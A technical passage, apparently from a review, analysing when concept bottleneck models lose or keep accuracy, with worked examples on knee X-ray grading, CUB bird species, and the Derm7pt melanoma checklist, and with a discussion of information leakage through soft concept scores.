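The counting argument extends to any number of yes-or-no concepts. For each profile, we find the most common answer and count how often it occurs. Applied to true labels, the same count shows where examples share a profile but have different labels. But the method needs many examples per profile. Twenty concepts have more than a million possible profiles, and a profile that occurs only once in the data will always seem to determine the answer.

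### Complete sets that nobody understands

Like I(Y;X|C), these scores do not depend on whether people can recognise the concepts. Yeh and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they call extremely stringent, the directions found by PCA maximise a squared-error version of their score. PCA selects the directions along which the activations vary most, whether or not they mean anything to a person. Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees concern the recovery of outputs, and that the meaning of the concepts must be evaluated separately. In experiments, meaningless concepts have matched the accuracy of real ones.

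Yeh and colleagues suggest that if concepts that make no sense to people score highly, the network may be basing its decisions on something hard to explain. That is possible, but a high score shows only that g could extract enough information from the concept scores, not that the network uses those concepts. The study with 20 students directly tested whether people could recognise the concepts, but only for coloured shapes in synthetic images. For the animals and the film reviews, the researchers supplied their own descriptions of the concepts.

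## Birds and knee X-rays: concept sets that were close to complete

In 2020, Koh and colleagues revived interest in concept bottlenecks with experiments on two tasks. Radiologists and birdwatchers already had a vocabulary for these tasks, so the researchers did not have to discover the concepts. On one task the models were more accurate than a network trained without concepts, and on the other the best of them came within a few percentage points of that network.

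The first task was to grade osteoarthritis from 36,369 X-rays of single knees. Radiologists had given each knee a Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the standard measure of severity. The concepts were ten features that radiologists also record, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space in particular parts of the knee. The second task was to identify which of 200 bird species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs from CUB, a public dataset. The concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

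Koh and colleagues used root mean square error (RMSE) for the X-rays because the grades are numbers, on a scale from 0 to 3. RMSE is roughly the typical distance between the predicted grade and the true one. For birds, the error is the share of photographs the model assigned to the wrong species.

| Model | X-ray grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
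| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, trained on labels only | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Network trained on labels, with concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The concept layer cost between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points on the birds. On the X-rays its cost was negative.

The last row helps explain the X-ray result. A bottleneck model learns from ten annotations per X-ray that the standard network never receives. The side-task network receives them too, but its predictions do not have to pass through the concepts. Its X-ray error of 0.425 is close to the bottleneck's 0.418, and the difference is within the variation between training runs. Most of the bottleneck's gain over the standard network may therefore come from the annotations. For birds, the best bottleneck's error is 2.4 points higher than the standard network's and 3.7 points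 higher than the side-task network's.

### What each training scheme teaches the label predictor

An independently trained label predictor learns only from the annotated concepts. A sequentially trained one learns from the encoder's outputs, so it can give less weight to concepts that the encoder often gets wrong. Sequential training reduced the X-ray error from 0.435 to 0.418 but made no clear difference for birds.

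Joint training minimises

label error + λ × (sum of the concept errors).

As λ approaches 0, the joint model becomes the standard network, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequentially trained model. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the X-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds. With λ this small, the encoder can shift its concept scores to help identify the species, even if the scores then match the concepts less accurately. The joint model's lead of about four points over the other bird bottlenecks may therefore come partly from information that the named attributes do not contain.

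The ranking changed when Koh and colleagues replaced all ten predicted X-ray concepts with the true values. The independent model then had the lowest error of the three, because its label predictor had learned from true values. They also trained a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, and correcting its concepts made its grades slightly less accurate.

### Why the X-ray concepts were nearly sufficient

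Radiologists use these features to decide the grade, so the features should contain most of what an X-ray reveals about it. Grades originally ran from 0 to 4, and the study that collected the X-rays recorded most of the features only for people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and set the missing features to zero. The features then could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades, in effect changing the label to one for which the features were closer to sufficient.

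The zeros themselves also carry information about the label, since a person received them only if neither knee had ever reached grade 2.

Koh and colleagues started with 18 features and dropped eight that were absent from at least 95% of the X-rays. Keeping these eight made the grading worse because there were too few positive examples for the encoder to learn them, even though removing a concept can never raise the highest accuracy possible in theory.

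The most direct test of sufficiency is to give the label predictor the true concepts. This bypasses the encoder, so any remaining error must come from the concept set, the label predictor or noise in the grades. Replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values reduced the RMSE from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, which roughly halved the squared error. Koh and colleagues graphed the error after replacing all ten but did not state its exact value.

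Even an error of 0.3 is well below the standard network's 0.441. A radiologist's concept values therefore predict the grade better than the network does from the X-ray, and much of the bottleneck's error must come from predicting the concepts from the image. The concept set may still not be exactly sufficient. Two radiologists graded each knee, and a third helped settle some of their disagreements, but only one recorded most of the features. If that person overlooked a bone spur, the X-ray contains information about the grade that the recorded concepts lack.

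### A species name in 112 letters

The bird attributes, by contrast, are sufficient because Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attributes. A single crowdworker, not a bird expert, had annotated each photograph, and the results were noisy. One worker might call a belly red where another called it rufous (reddish-brown). Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the annotation "black wings", every crow received it. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which cut the number from 312 to 112.

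Every photograph of a species now has the same concept profile. If two species also shared a profile, no label predictor could use the concepts to tell them apart. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that each species has a unique profile. A lookup table can therefore map true profiles to species without error, so the accuracy ceiling is 100% and I(Y;X|C) = 0. Havasi and colleagues, who used the same 112 attributes, likewise treat the set as complete.

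But this sufficiency is almost trivial. Each species has exactly one profile, which no other species shares, so the profile is just the species name encoded in 112 attributes. Eight well-chosen yes-or-no attributes could do the same, since they allow 2⁸ = 256 profiles. Using this set is therefore close to using the label as its own concept, except that each attribute has a meaning.

To measure how much the vote had contributed, Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to name the species from the same 112 attributes, as crowdworkers had originally recorded them for each photograph. The best reached an accuracy of 37.5%, far above the 0.5% expected from guessing but less than half of what the bottleneck models achieve. An image model could exceed 37.5%, because the annotations contain mistakes and a yes or no leaves out shades of colour that the model could use. Still, the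 result suggests that the attributes visible in a single photograph are far from sufficient to identify the species.

The voted and original annotations agree on only about 82% of attributes, which leaves about 20 disagreements per photograph. Some arise because the vote assigns a leg colour to a bird whose legs are out of view. Others arise because males and females look different, and the vote keeps only the more common appearance. Restricting the comparison to annotations that the workers were sure of raised agreement only to 84%.

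The encoders in Koh and colleagues' bird models matched the voted attributes about 97% of the time. An encoder that output exactly what the crowdworkers saw would match those attributes only 82% of the time. To do better, an encoder must infer attributes from clues to the species, so it does much of the classification that the label predictor is supposed to do.

Saralajew and colleagues found evidence of this in a model that computes each concept score from a patch of 33 × 33 pixels. They checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay near the right part of the bird. When the model was trained on voted attributes, it did for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes, because the model often used the head as evidence for the body, wings and tail. When the model was trained on the original annotations, the figures were 59% and 46%. The concept scores of a similar model that could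 use the whole image also contained far more information about the species. A simple classifier could identify the species of 72% of birds from those scores, compared with 43% from the patch model's scores.

### Four wrong attributes per bird

If the voted profiles are sufficient, the accuracy lost on birds must have another source, such as errors in predicting the attributes. The independent and sequential encoders got 3.4% of attributes wrong, or about four of the 112 for an average bird.

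The effect of four mistakes depends on how much the species' profiles differ. Suppose the label predictor chooses the species whose profile differs from the predicted one in the fewest attributes. If every other species differs from the true one in at least nine attributes, four mistakes cannot change the answer, because the predicted profile differs from the true species in four attributes and from any other in at least five. Two similar sparrow species may differ in far fewer than nine, so four mistakes could cause the predictor to confuse them.

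The mistakes are also concentrated in some of the birds. If each attribute had an independent 3.4% chance of being wrong, only 0.966¹¹² ≈ 2% of birds would have a perfect profile. When Havasi and colleagues repeated the experiment, their independently trained model predicted all 112 attributes correctly for 48% of birds. If its average error was also 3.4%, the remaining birds had about seven wrong attributes each. We would expect this pattern from an encoder that recognises species. When it mistakes one sparrow for another, it mispredicts most of the attributes on which the two species differ, so its output closely matches the profile of the wrong species.

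The form of the label predictor also affects how much damage a wrong attribute does. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) compared linear predictors with logical rules that require every attribute in a list to hold. With all 112 bird attributes, the rules had an error of nearly 100%. The researchers attribute this to a rule failing when even one attribute is wrong. Linear predictors were much more robust, because one wrong attribute shifts their weighted total but doesn't decide the answer by itself.

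Havasi and colleagues blame a limitation of the encoder for the remaining gap. An ordinary encoder predicts each attribute separately, without checking that the predictions fit together. Their autoregressive encoder predicts the attributes one after another, using the image and the values already chosen. With hard concepts, this raised the share of perfect profiles from 68% to 81% and species accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%. The standard network of Koh and colleagues reached 82.5%, so the remaining gap is less than one percentage point if the two experiments are comparable.

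### When separate probabilities lose the answer

Separate predictions can lose the answer completely, even when the concept set is sufficient and every probability is correct. Take the hall light with two switches again. The concepts c₁ and c₂ are the switch positions, each equally likely to be up or down, and the label is

Y = c₁ XOR c₂.

The true positions of the two switches are a sufficient concept set. Suppose a photograph shows whether the hall is lit but doesn't show the switches. It reveals only whether the two positions agree.

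If the hall is lit, the switches are equally likely to be (up, down) or (down, up). If it is dark, they are equally likely to be (up, up) or (down, down). Either way, each switch is up with probability ½, so a perfect encoder outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every photograph. Because this output is constant, no label predictor can get more than half the answers right. In the notation used earlier, A(X) = A(C) = 1 but A(Ĉ) = 0.5, so the loss comes from passing on a separate probability for each switch, not from the concept set.

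The encoder would need to pass on the probabilities of whole profiles. For a lit hall, these are ½ for (up, down), ½ for (down, up) and 0 for the other two, which is enough to determine the label. Multiplying the separate switch probabilities instead gives ¼ for each of the four profiles. An autoregressive encoder avoids this problem by choosing the first switch's position at random and then giving the second the opposite position whenever the hall is lit. The resulting profile always gives the correct label, even if the switch positions are incorrect.

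Separate probabilities are harmless if the image settles every concept, because they are then all 0 or 1. They are also harmless if the concept set is sufficient and the label's probability is a weighted sum of the concepts,

P(Y=1|c) = a + Σ bᵢcᵢ,

because averaging over all possible profiles gives

P(Y=1|x) = a + Σ bᵢP(cᵢ=1|x),

however the concepts depend on one another. No such sum can express XOR.

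Havasi and colleagues also tested a hospital task that lies between these extremes. The label is an early warning score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs, such as three for very low blood pressure. The 22 concepts determine the score exactly. A separate probability for each concept is enough to calculate the average score, but finding the most likely score requires knowing which abnormalities tend to occur together. The autoregressive encoder raised accuracy from 46.6% to 48.5%. More than half the answers were still wrong despite the complete concept set, mainly because the patient data left many concepts uncertain.

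Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules, have studied the same problem. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proved that when networks treat concepts as independent, common training objectives push them towards overconfident predictions. A follow-up, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), tested networks on XOR with pairs of handwritten zeros and ones. The networks learned only from whether the two digits differed, so nothing in the data showed which shape was the zero. All 20 networks learned to predict the label, but 11 had the digits swapped.

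A network that represented this ambiguity would give each digit a probability of 0.5, but if it treats the digits as independent, it can then no longer predict the label. When the digits differed, a network with one output for each of the four combinations gave (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each and still predicted the label correctly. As *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out, independence is a modelling choice, and results like these apply only to systems that make it.

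### When the concept layer improves accuracy

On the X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data was as accurate as the standard network trained on all of it. It needed roughly 16,000 fewer X-rays than the full training set of 21,340, but each one it used required ten extra annotations. When radiologists already have the image in front of them, adding these annotations may cost less than recruiting more patients. There was no similar reduction in data on the birds, where the joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the standard network only when data were scarce.

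The bird bottlenecks did outperform the standard network when the backgrounds changed between training and testing. Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. They gave each species its own type of background for training, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds among the species for the test. The standard network's error rose to 62.7%, while the three bottlenecks had errors between 48.2% and 49.6%. Many species share a black wing, so the encoder learns that concept against many backgrounds and is less likely to associate it with any of them.

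In 2024, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar offered a theory of when such gains occur in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*. They consider a pretrained network such as CLIP, which represents images and text as points in the same space. Each image becomes a list of d numbers, and each concept is a direction in that space. They assume that the label is an exact linear function of the d numbers and that the inputs vary equally in all directions. They compare a linear model fitted to all d numbers with one fitted to the scores for k concepts, using n examples and squared error.

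The important quantity is the misspecification ε, the part of the true rule that lies outside the directions spanned by the concepts. If the label has variance 1, ε is the share of that variance that the concepts cannot explain. In this setting, ε = 0 means that the concept set is sufficient. Their main theorem is

error(concepts) = [1 − n(d − k)/((d + 2)(d − 1))] · error(all d) + n[1/d + (d − n)/((d + 2)(d − 1))] · ε.

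They conclude from this that a good set should have a small ε and as few concepts as possible, and that a small ε matters more as the number of examples grows.

However, the formula does not give the error of a regression on the concepts. For d = 512, k = 20, n = 100 and ε = 0, it gives an error of 0.65, but the error should be 0 because 100 noiseless examples are more than enough to determine 20 weights exactly. The proof replaces the pseudoinverse (a generalised inverse) of a product of matrices with the product of their pseudoinverses, which is not valid in general. The result holds instead for a model fitted to all d numbers and then restricted to the concept directions.

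The correct error is easy to derive if the inputs also follow a normal distribution. The part of the label that the concepts miss then acts as random noise with variance ε, and the standard result for linear regression gives

error(concepts) = ε · [1 + k/(n − k − 1)], for n > k + 1.

The model that uses all d numbers has an error of 1 − n/d when n is at most d. The table compares it with two possible concept sets for d = 512.

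| Training examples | All 512 numbers | 20 concepts, ε = 0.1 | 100 concepts, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.795 | 0.124 | 0.260 |
| 150 | 0.707 | 0.116 | 0.030 |
| 300 | 0.414 | 0.107 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.023 | 0.104 | 0.013 |

The practical advice still holds after the correction. The small concept set is best with very few examples, but the larger set soon overtakes it, and with enough data the unrestricted model beats any set that leaves something out. The unrestricted model's error reaches 0 at 512 examples, but only because the theory assumes noise-free labels.

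A second theorem concerns misleading features, such as an outdoor background in a dataset where most dogs are outdoors and most cats indoors. The bias such a feature introduces is proportional to how closely its direction aligns with the concept's. A concept such as "floppy ears" should be safe if it has little to do with being outdoors. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also consider errors in the concept scores. Noise in one score shrinks its estimated weight towards zero and distorts the weights of the others, so a set that would be sufficient with accurate scores may still perform poorly if the encoder is unreliable.

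They tested these ideas with concepts proposed by GPT-4 and scored by CLIP. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, they varied the number of training examples from 40 to 10,000. As expected, smaller concept sets did better with few examples and larger sets did better with many. The baseline was the list of numbers CLIP uses to represent each image. The concept scores are computed from that list, so by the data processing inequality they cannot add information, and their advantage must come from making the rule easier to learn.

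For the dogs and cats, the concept model's advantage grew as the training data became more unbalanced between indoor and outdoor scenes. But the researchers had checked by hand that no concept described the surroundings. Their result therefore shows that a concept set can help when its designer knows which feature will mislead the model.

Another 12 tests used new settings, such as dogs with shelves after training on dogs with boats or surfboards. The concept model was more accurate in all 12, usually by more than ten percentage points. But each test contained only one of the two classes, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would have scored 100% on the dog tests. Images of cats in new settings would have shown how much of the advantage came from recognising dogs better rather than just answering "dog" more often.

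## A skin-cancer checklist with a provable accuracy ceiling

The bird attributes had an accuracy ceiling of 100% because a majority vote gave each species its own profile. Medical annotations describe individual patients, and two patients can have the same profile but different diagnoses. Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026), in *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, counted these conflicts in Derm7pt, a public dataset of 1,011 skin lesions. Each lesion has a dermoscopic image, taken through a magnifier that shows structures just below the skin's surface. Of these lesions, 252 are labeled as melanoma, the most dangerous kind of skin cancer, and the rest as non-melanoma.

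The concepts are the seven criteria of a checklist that dermatologists introduced in 1998. *AI-Enhanced 7-Point Checklist for Melanoma Detection Using Clinical Knowledge Graphs* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how doctors use it. A doctor gives two points for each major criterion that looks suspicious and one point for each minor one. A total of three or more calls for further tests, often including a biopsy, though some doctors order tests at a single point.

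| Criterion | Points | Possible values in Derm7pt | Value with the highest share of melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 2 | 3 | Atypical: 60% of 230 lesions |
| Blue-whitish veil | 2 | 2 | Present: 62% of 195 |
| Vascular structures | 2 | 8 | Linear irregular: 94% of 18 |
| Pigmentation | 1 | 5 | Diffuse irregular: 48% of 265 |
| Streaks | 1 | 3 | Irregular: 61% of 251 |
| Dots and globules | 1 | 3 | Irregular: 49% of 448 |
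| Regression structures | 1 | 4 | Combinations: 61% of 99 |

Nápoles and colleagues used the recorded values instead of the points. Multiplying the numbers in the third column gives 8,640 possible profiles, of which 305 occur in the data.

### From 305 profiles to 92.1%

A rule that uses only the profile must give the same answer for every image with that profile. In 255 of the profiles, all the images have the same diagnosis, so a rule can get all 705 of those images right.

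The other 50 profiles contain both melanomas and other lesions, and cover 306 images. For example, four lesions have irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a blue-whitish veil. Two are melanomas and two are not, so any rule gets two of the four wrong. In each conflicting profile, a rule can be right about at most the images with the more common diagnosis. Nápoles and colleagues counted 226 such images across the 50 profiles. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

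(705 + 226) / 1,011 = 931 / 1,011 = 92.1%.

A rule that always gives the more common diagnosis for each profile reaches exactly this figure, so the ceiling cannot be lower. Answering "not melanoma" for every image would achieve 75.1%.

The same counts also limit I(Y;X|C). If we treat the 1,011 images as the whole population, each image determines its own label, so H(Y|X) = 0 and I(Y;X|C) equals H(Y|C). Consistent profiles add nothing to H(Y|C). A conflicting profile in which a share γ of the images has the less common diagnosis adds the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability γ.

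This entropy is at least 2γ bits. Since 80 images have the less common diagnosis for their profile, I(Y;X|C) is at least 2 × 80/1,011 = 0.16 bits. Its maximum is 0.25 bits, reached when every conflicting profile has the same γ of 80/306 = 0.26. The label's entropy is 0.81 bits, so the profiles carry between 69% and 80% of the information about the diagnosis. The task version of the completeness score, corrected for the most common answer, is (931 − 759)/(1,011 − 759) = 0.68.

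For patients in general, H(Y|X) is not zero, because a biopsy can reveal a melanoma that no one could have identified with certainty from the image. Suppose two lesions share a profile, and each has a 50% chance of being a melanoma given everything in its image. They may receive different diagnoses even though the profile has lost no diagnostic information from the image. A conflict therefore limits A(C), the best accuracy possible from the concepts, but does not prove that the concepts are insufficient. The accuracy lost by using the concept layer is A(X) − A(C), and the count of conflicts does not determine A(X).

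### One profile, two diagnoses

Nápoles and colleagues show two images with the same annotations for all seven criteria. One lesion is a melanoma and the other is a seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth.

The checklist was designed to tell melanomas from nevi (moles), as *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma* recounts, and was not meant for this comparison. Its developers tested it on 117 melanomas and 225 atypical nevi, according to *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (2021). *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* places it in the second step of a two-step diagnosis. The first step is to decide whether the lesion comes from pigment-producing cells, and a seborrheic keratosis does not.

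Derm7pt omits that first step. *A Novel Perspective for Multi-modal Multi-label Skin Lesion Classification* (2024) lists 575 nevi in the dataset, along with 45 seborrheic keratoses, 42 basal cell carcinomas (another skin cancer) and 97 miscellaneous lesions. The seven criteria do not include the small cysts and plugged openings that help doctors recognise a seborrheic keratosis. Adding these features as concepts might resolve some conflicts.

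They would not resolve all of them, because some melanomas closely resemble seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths. In *Seborrheic Keratosis-Like Melanoma*, Venturi, Cedirian and colleagues (2025) studied 60 melanomas that doctors had first suspected were seborrheic keratoses. All 60 met at least one of the seven criteria, and 52 had irregular pigmentation, the most common. But in Derm7pt, just over half of the lesions with diffuse irregular pigmentation are not melanomas.

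The conflict between the two images may also be an annotation error. When Nápoles and colleagues re-examined the photographs, they judged that the blood vessels in one were not hairpin vessels, which form symmetric loops, because they looked fragmented and irregular. The distinction matters because 27% of the 15 lesions with hairpin vessels are melanomas, compared with 94% of the 18 with linear irregular vessels. The researchers proposed a new profile for the image, subject to expert approval. If experts gave the two images different profiles, this conflict would disappear without any new concept.

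### When a missed cancer matters more than a false alarm

Of the 252 melanomas, 136 (54%) share a profile with a lesion that is not a melanoma, whereas only 30% of all images have conflicting profiles. Nápoles and colleagues infer that the criteria discriminate less well for melanomas than for other lesions.

Part of this difference arises because melanomas are rarer. If the profiles were unrelated to the diagnosis and each occurred exactly twice, about 75% of melanomas would share a profile with a non-melanoma, but only 25% of non-melanomas would share one with a melanoma.

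The overlap forces a choice between missed cancers and false alarms, whatever its cause. The table shows three ways to classify the 50 conflicting profiles, assuming the rule gets every consistent profile right.

| Answer for conflicting profiles | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The more common diagnosis | 80 missed melanomas and false alarms combined | 92.1% |
| Always "melanoma" | 170 false alarms | 83.2% |
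| Always "not melanoma" | 136 missed melanomas | 86.5% |

A rule that uses only the profile and misses no melanoma must therefore raise at least 170 false alarms, or 22% of the lesions that are not melanomas. The rule in the last row is more accurate than the one in the second, though it misses more than half of the melanomas.

*Interpreting mechanisms of prediction for skin cancer diagnosis using multi-task learning* (Coppola, Lee and Guan, 2020) found a similar contrast on the dataset's 395 test images. Applying the checklist to the expert annotations, and treating any lesion with at least one point as a melanoma, caught 100 of the 101 melanomas but flagged 173 of the 294 other lesions, for an accuracy of 56%. Coppola, Lee and Guan then trained a network to predict both the criteria and the diagnosis. Applying the checklist to the network's predicted criteria caught 90 melanomas with an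 accuracy of 50%. The network's direct diagnosis was 77% accurate but caught only 25 of the melanomas.

The checklist is especially weak at detecting small melanomas. *Dermoscopy of Small Diameter Melanomas with the Diagnostic Feasibility of Selected Algorithms* reports that a revised version detected 98.3% of melanomas larger than 5 mm but only 60% of smaller ones. A model limited to these criteria may therefore do worst on the cancers doctors most want to find early.

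### Would the ceiling hold for new patients?

The 1,011 images share 305 profiles, an average of 3.3 images per profile. A profile that occurs only once cannot conflict with anything, so it is counted as perfectly informative. If every image had a unique profile, the ceiling would be 100% even if the concept values were random.

Profiles with more patients have a weaker form of the same bias. Suppose 30% of all patients with a certain profile have a melanoma. The best rule is to answer "not melanoma", which is right for 70% of them. If the dataset contains one such patient, the count gives 100%. If it contains two, the count gives 100% when they have the same diagnosis, which has probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and 50% otherwise, so the average is 79%. With five patients the average is 75%, and with ten it is 71%. The average can never fall below 70%, because the count uses the most common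 diagnosis in the dataset for each profile, which is right for at least as many of those patients as "not melanoma" is.

So 92.1% is probably too high for new patients. To check, one could learn the most common diagnosis for each profile from some patients and test that rule on others. This estimate would err on the low side, because a rule learned from limited data cannot, on average, beat the best possible rule. The ceiling would then lie between the two estimates.

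Small numbers also make it hard to tell which profiles are truly ambiguous. Nine of the 50 conflicting profiles contain equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions, and Nápoles and colleagues conclude that these profiles don't help with the diagnosis. But four of the five they list contain only two images. Even if 90% of patients with a profile had a melanoma, two randomly chosen patients would have different diagnoses 18% of the time.

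They also suggest that annotation mistakes would produce conflicts in which the less common diagnosis makes up under 20% of a profile. Its average share is 31%, which they take as a sign of genuine uncertainty. But a single mistake in a profile of five or fewer images produces a share of at least 20%.

Annotation mistakes may be common. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022) asked five dermatologists with varying experience to examine 200 images. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, features corresponding to the seven criteria scored between 0.35 (the veil) and 0.47 (regression).

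Experts disagree even about textbook examples. In *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features* (Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues), 20 experts annotated 248 images that specialists had submitted as clear examples of 31 features. Agreement was good or excellent for only 14 of the features. It was excellent for irregular globules but poor for irregular dots. Derm7pt combines these two features into one criterion, which appears in 79% of the images with conflicting profiles and 29% of the rest.

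Mistakes like these can make a sufficient concept set insufficient. Suppose half of all lesions are melanomas, and a visible sign is present in every melanoma and in nothing else. The sign itself determines the diagnosis, but if annotators record it wrongly 10% of the time, no model using only their annotations can exceed 90% accuracy, and I(Y;X|C) rises from 0 to 0.47 bits. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) found in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* that even moderate noise in training annotations reduced accuracy and made interventions less effective, with a vulnerable subset of concepts causing most of the loss.

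In a small dataset, however, noise can also raise the measured ceiling. It scatters similar lesions over more profiles, so each profile tends to have fewer images that could conflict. Better annotations of Derm7pt could therefore raise or lower the 92.1% figure.

### Removing the conflicts

Nápoles and colleagues argue that concept bottleneck models should not train on contradictory examples, and they created two filtered datasets. The first omits all 306 images in conflicting profiles. This leaves 705 images and raises the ceiling to 100%, but only 116 of the 252 melanomas remain. The second omits only the 170 conflicting images that are not melanomas, which leaves 841 images and keeps every melanoma.

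They give the second dataset a ceiling of 83.2%, but their own formula gives 100%, because the filter removes the non-melanomas from each conflicting profile and leaves only melanomas. The 83.2% figure is the share of images that the filter keeps (841 of 1,011). Two of their models reached 85% accuracy on the filtered test images, above the supposed ceiling.

The experiments used 19 different image networks as concept encoders. Each encoder assigns one hard value to each criterion, and the label predictor receives only these values. During training, the encoder learns only from the concept annotations, so diagnosis errors adjust only the label predictor.

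| Filtered dataset | Best diagnostic accuracy | Share of images that are not melanomas | Concept accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 705 images | 90% | 84% | 70% |
| 841 images | 85% | 70% | 70% |

The diagnostic accuracies do not predict how the models would perform in a clinic, because the researchers filtered the test images too. The second filter uses the diagnosis to decide which test images to remove. A clinic would also have to diagnose patients whose harmless moles have the same profile as a melanoma.

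A concept accuracy of 70% means that about two of the seven criteria are wrong in an average image. If the errors were independent, only 0.7⁷ ≈ 8% of images would have all seven correct. Other researchers have also found these criteria hard to predict. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) reports average scores of 0.82 and 0.85 for two concept models on Derm7pt. The score is the probability that a model ranks an image that meets a criterion above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

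### How a model with hard concepts can exceed the ceiling

The theorem of Nápoles and colleagues applies to rules that give the same answer for any two images with the same annotated profile. It does not support their corollary that no concept bottleneck model with hard concepts can exceed 92.1% accuracy on the full dataset. A trained model uses its own predicted profiles, which can differ between two images that the annotators described identically. The model can then diagnose both correctly.

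In an extreme case, an encoder could predict "irregular streaks" for every melanoma and "no streaks" for every other lesion. The label predictor could then get every diagnosis right from this one hard concept.

An encoder can get most concepts right and still let the model exceed the ceiling. The best rule based on the annotations makes 80 errors. Suppose an encoder reproduces every annotation except in those 80 images, to which it assigns profiles that occur nowhere else in the data. More than 8,000 such profiles are available, and the label predictor can link each one to the correct diagnosis. Even if all seven values are wrong in those 80 images, the encoder's concept accuracy is 92%, and the model's diagnostic accuracy is 100%. A real encoder with a concept accuracy of 70% departs from the annotations far more often.

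In the earlier notation, the theorem limits A(C), while the model's limit is A(Ĉ), which can be higher even when the concepts are hard. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also reports leakage through yes-or-no concepts. A model with soft concepts can exceed the ceiling even more easily, because two images with the same yes-or-no values rarely have exactly the same scores.

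An encoder is much less likely to develop an artificial code for melanoma if diagnostic errors don't adjust it, but leakage is still possible. The bird encoders learned to infer the colour of a body part from the bird's head. Similarly, a skin-lesion encoder might predict irregular streaks because the lesion looks like a melanoma in other respects, and its mistakes would then carry information about the diagnosis. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage by training one linear classifier on the predicted concepts and another on the annotated ones, then comparing how well they predict the label.

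Nápoles and colleagues write that any concept bottleneck model with an accuracy above 92.1% must be exploiting leaked information. This limit does not apply to models tested on a different selection of lesions, such as *CFCML* (2026), which uses only the 827 melanomas and nevi, which have their own ceiling. A model could also exceed the limit without leakage if its encoder read an image more accurately than the annotators did. If it recognised the irregular vessels in the photograph that the researchers re-examined, it could use a correct concept value to separate that image from the other one with the same annotations. Comparing the model's predictions with new annotations from several experts who did not know the diagnosis would help to distinguish such corrections from leakage.

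## Concept probabilities that carry more than the concept

A concept bottleneck model can match a black box's accuracy with an insufficient concept set if its concept scores carry information that the true concept values lack. Soft concepts, which are scored as probabilities, make this easy. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but a probability can also vary with anything else in the image, and the label predictor learns to use whatever variation improves its predictions.

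In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with two concepts irrelevant to the task. They removed every 4 and 5 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones, with equal numbers of each, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so all images shared one concept profile and the accuracy ceiling was 50%.

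The researchers first trained the concept encoder without labels showing which digits were odd. They then froze it and trained a label predictor on its two probabilities. The model reached 69% accuracy on new images.

### When 0.01 and 0.03 both mean no

A neural network derives a concept's probability from how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no. The probability therefore varies with that distance even when every input is on the "no" side. In the digit experiment, the scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5" had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most. That position alone is enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

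Suppose the data contain equal numbers of nines and sixes, and the only concept is "is a 4". A nine looks slightly more like a four than a six does, so the encoder gives every nine a probability of 0.03 and every six a probability of 0.01. Both are correctly read as "no", so the encoder's concept accuracy is 100%. The label predictor can then tell odd from even without error by setting a threshold at 0.02. In the earlier notation, A(C) = 0.5 but A(Ĉ) = A(X) = 1. The concept layer loses no accuracy, although the true concept carries no information about the label.

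Rounding both probabilities to 0 brings the accuracy back down to 50%. Similarly, if a user intervenes by replacing the 0.03 for a nine with the correct value of 0, the model wrongly answers "even".

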